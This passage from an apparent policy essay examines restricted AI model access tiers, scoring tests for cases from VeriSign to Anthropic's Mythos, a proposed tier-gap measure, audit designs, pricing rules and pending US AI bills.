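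| Encryption limits and VeriSign's certificates | until 2000 | until 2000 | no | few | partly | limit yes, premium no | no |
| Nvidia's mining limit | no hazard | no | unclear | n/a | yes | yes | unclear |
| Nvidia's export chips | partly | yes | no, from 2025 | n/a | yes | unclear | yes, by law |
| Microsoft's logs | no | no | unclear | n/a | yes | n/a | no |
| Grok's paywall | no | no | unclear | n/a | partly | no | no |
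| Fable and Mythos | mostly | mostly | yes | partly | partly | too early | partly |
| Anthropic's limit on rival models | unclear | yes | yes | no | not at launch | too early | little to lose |
| OpenAI's cyber tiers | mostly | yes | unclear | mostly large ones | partly | too early | briefly |

In the VeriSign entry, the competitors are other certificate sellers, which needed a place on the browsers' built-in list. Nvidia's export chips fail on the premium because the government asked for a share of revenue unrelated to the cost of reviewing licenses. Microsoft never claimed that withholding the email record made anyone safer, so its case is mainly an example of an ordinary commercial version that leaves out a protection.

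Anthropic's limit on building rival models passes both tests about money but fails the test about competitors. A regulator who looked only at prices would have found nothing wrong with it, because a company that wants to hold back a rival has no reason to sell that rival an exemption.

The tests overlap, and some matter more than others, so counting the yes answers would be misleading. If anyone with a credit card can buy a truly dangerous ability, the limit protects few people, however well the company discloses it. The tests also need to be repeated over time. The certificates in the VeriSign row would have passed the first two tests in 1998 and failed both a few years later.

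### Besanson's measure of the gap between tiers

Besanson proposes a number that could tell a regulator when to look more closely at a restricted model. It is the product of two quantities:

- The tier gap is the difference between the restricted and general models' test scores, divided by the restricted model's score. If they score 100 and 70, the gap is 0.3.
- The exclusivity is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model.

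Besanson estimates that the gap on cybersecurity tests between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which was Anthropic's best general model at the time, is 0.25 to 0.40. Besanson also assumes that 95 percent of customers are excluded. Multiplying the gap by that share gives 0.24 to 0.38, which is above the proposed threshold of 0.2. The threshold applies only if the company has not been transparent enough about the restriction.

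The 95 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Besanson's other numbers. Admitting twelve partners out of more than 300,000 business customers would exclude over 99.99 percent of them. Correcting the figure barely changes the result, which becomes 0.25 to 0.40, but the calculation has a weakness because it counts all of Anthropic's customers, most of whom have no use for a hacking tool. If Anthropic had admitted 12,000 organizations instead of twelve, 96 percent of its customers would still have been excluded and the result would have fallen by only 4 percent. With a gap of 0.4, Anthropic would have to admit half of its customers to get below the threshold. Counting only customers with a legitimate need would work better. If 1,000 security organizations qualified and Anthropic admitted 900, exclusivity would be 0.1.

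The measure also penalizes the ability that might justify a restriction, because the gap grows as the withheld model gets better at hacking. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when its classifiers blocked requests, so scoring it against Mythos 5 on those tests gives a gap of 1 and a product close to 1. The June arrangement would look far worse than the April one, even though the public had gained a much stronger general model. On OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber is similar, about 0.98.

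Ordinary paid tiers, by contrast, score very low. For models available only on paid plans, Besanson gives Google a gap of 0.15 and an exclusivity of 0.20, which multiply to 0.03. The measure therefore detects exclusion and not price discrimination, which may be reasonable if the aim is to find customers who can't get a model at any price. A regulator should treat a high score as a reason to ask questions.

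Besanson does not derive the threshold of 0.2 from the model, and labels several other inputs as judgments, including the cost of switching suppliers and the importance of AI to a product. These inputs matter because Besanson suggests imposing duties only when four conditions hold together, and the tier measure can satisfy only one of them. Another condition requires a score above 0.5 for competition between the company and its own customers across several kinds of product. Mythos Preview's cyber tier scores 0.30, so it should not qualify, yet Besanson lists it for conditional oversight and a fresh assessment at each release.

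### Three duties and two audits

Besanson would give a company under these rules three duties when it restricts access to a model. It would have to publish its reason for the restriction beforehand. It would have to admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need and not exclude competitors for commercial reasons, and auditors would check that it did so. It would also have to publish the technical conditions for releasing the model more widely, and review them regularly. A company that met all three duties would get the benefit of the doubt.

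Besanson concluded in April 2026 that Anthropic had met these criteria, citing its statement of purpose, the presence of Google and Microsoft among its partners, and its commitment to a broad release once safeguards were ready. That seems generous, because admitting two large competitors doesn't show that Anthropic admitted everyone with a similar need, and a promise to wait for adequate safeguards is not a technical condition unless the company says how it will measure them.

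A company using safety as a pretext could easily satisfy the first duty. If Rohm & Haas had put arsenic in its plastic powder, it could truthfully have warned that the powder was unsafe for dentures. Besanson's analysis implies a stricter standard. A restriction benefits society if the expected harm from open release, multiplied by the share the restriction prevents, exceeds what customers lose. None of the three duties requires the company to estimate these amounts.

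Publishing a reason is still useful because investigators can compare it with the company's conduct, as the European Commission did with Hilti's claims. The reason has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, though. A company could be held to "We will withhold exploit-writing until outside testers can no longer get past our classifier", but not to "we take safety seriously".

Besanson also outlines two audits, one of which checks whether competitors get worse service. The auditor sends identical requests through the company's own app and its API at the same time on the same day, then compares speed and errors. The auditor repeats this for months, across regions, price plans and levels of traffic, to separate lasting differences from temporary shortages. The app may also have its own instructions, search tools or stored answers, so the auditor has to decide which of these to equalize and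 which might be unfair advantages. Besanson suggests tolerating a quality gap of 0.10 to 0.15, partly because no comparison will be exact.

The other audit gives the same set of tests to approved and unapproved customers. If access depends on a tier, their scores should form two separate clusters instead of varying gradually. For Fable and Mythos, this audit would mostly confirm what Anthropic has announced. It would be more useful for finding a hidden limit like the one in Fable 5 at launch, but the auditor would need an unrestricted version and many tests. If the limit lowered the success rate on a type of research task from 60 to 55 percent, the auditor would need about 1,500 independent tasks on each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

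Both audits can show that a difference exists, but an investigator would need internal documents or some of the other tests to learn why the company created it.

### What equal prices would do

A regulator could try to remove the commercial motive by requiring the same price for both versions. In the earlier example of 100 professionals and 300 ordinary users, the company would then earn more by charging 100 and selling only to the professionals than by charging everyone 18. The table compares this rule with a cap on the premium.

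| Rule | General version | Full version | Revenue | Ordinary users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 88 | 14,200 | 300 |
| Equal prices, if the company chooses 18 | 18 | 18 | 7,200 | 300 |
| Equal prices, if the company chooses 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Premium of at most 5 | 18 | 23 | 7,700 | 300 |
| Premium of at most 30 | 18 | 48 | 10,200 | 300 |

The rule hurts the professionals it was meant to help, because each now pays 12 more. The company loses 4,200, and 300 people lose a useful program. The safety restriction hasn't changed.

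Equal prices are more profitable when the company has more ordinary users. If it had at least 456 of them instead of 300, it would earn more by charging everyone 18. Competition can also lead to equal prices by preventing the company from charging 100. Anthropic has strong rivals and many customers who never need to write an exploit, which may be why it can offer Fable and Mythos at one price. It also charges by the token, so a security firm that uses the model heavily still pays far more than an occasional user.

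Limiting the premium to the cost of checking customers has the same problem. If the check costs 5 per professional, the company can charge 18 and 23, for revenue of 7,700. It would again do better by charging 100 and serving only professionals. In this example, the premium has to exceed 28 before the company prefers to keep ordinary users. A cap of 30 would therefore save each professional 40 while the company kept serving ordinary users, but a regulator could find that number only by knowing what customers were willing to pay.

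Besanson recommends against cost-based pricing for AI access because it would discourage innovation, but grants that it is simple and verifiable. That second claim is doubtful here, because two versions of one model share almost all the cost of training, and accountants can divide that cost in many defensible ways. A vetting team has a clear cost, so a regulator could more safely cap only the application fee and require the company to explain any further premium.

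### Independent checks and expiry dates

An outside organization could check customers' credentials once and issue an approval that every AI company had to accept. A new security firm could then get access without depending on the goodwill of a company it competes with. Toh and Jain want a standards body to publish the criteria for each tier, the evidence it requires and the conditions of access, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical rules for the internet. The comparison is a little optimistic, because companies follow internet standards mainly so their products work together, while AI companies gain less from accepting each other's customers.

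A shared credential would also be more tempting to steal, since it would give access to several dangerous models at once. Each company would still need the power to suspend users who misbehaved, but it should have to report each suspension to the outside organization, which could overturn it if the evidence was poor. This remedy directly addresses the exclusion of competitors, but not price.

Expiry dates would help keep restrictions from outlasting their purpose. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, shows how they could work for government orders. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only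 on a fresh finding, and would have to lift it once the risk had passed. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

Applying the same rule to a company's own restrictions would be riskier, because a missed deadline could release a dangerous ability to everyone. Letting only the price premium expire would be safer. After 90 days without new evidence of danger, the company could keep withholding the ability from the public but could no longer charge approved customers extra for it. Under this rule, VeriSign's premium would have ended soon after the export rules did. But a company would have a financial incentive to keep finding danger, so somebody else should do the testing.

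### What the bills in Congress cover

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make several of these tests easier to apply, though it would not regulate tiers directly. A developer releasing a new frontier model would have to publish a report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. Outsiders could then compare what the developer withheld with the dangers it had found. Knowingly false statements could cost up to $1 million a day.

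The bill would not require the developer to explain why it charged more for one version, or to publish which customers it had rejected. The developer could also remove details that would reveal how its safeguards work. If it released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could send the report only to the government and delay publication until a wider release. A program like Glasswing might qualify if its participants had agreed to confidentiality, so the public might not see the company's reasons while access was most restricted. The bill also would not clearly have prevented Fable's hidden limit on AI research, since Anthropic had described that limit in its system card and hidden only its effect on particular answers.

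The bill would help most by giving auditors access. Large developers would need a yearly audit by a firm with no financial stake in them, and could not make the firm's payment depend on the result. The auditor could see records, systems and unredacted reports, and question staff. But the audit would check only whether the developer had followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. A company could pass while charging a large premium or rejecting a qualified competitor, unless its plan contained promises about pricing or access. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by having the same auditors examine a sample of access decisions and any internal forecasts of revenue from the tiers.

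*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act. It describes new evaluations and government powers to block dangerous models, but mentions no rule on which customers qualify for a tier or what a company may charge them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act, but doesn't mention access tiers or their prices either.

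Two of the proposals could still change the incentives behind tiers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. If officials approved a model on condition that the company restrict its hacking abilities, and the company could charge customers any price for an exemption, it would be in much the same position as VeriSign in the 1990s. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give them a stronger reason to restrict dangerous abilities. It would also make it harder to tell whether a company had restricted them out of concern for victims or fear of lawsuits.

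States may act before any federal law passes. As Hashim and colleagues point out, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could require companies to publish their admission criteria or justify a premium. Some companies may also have outside auditors before then, because a White House group called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.
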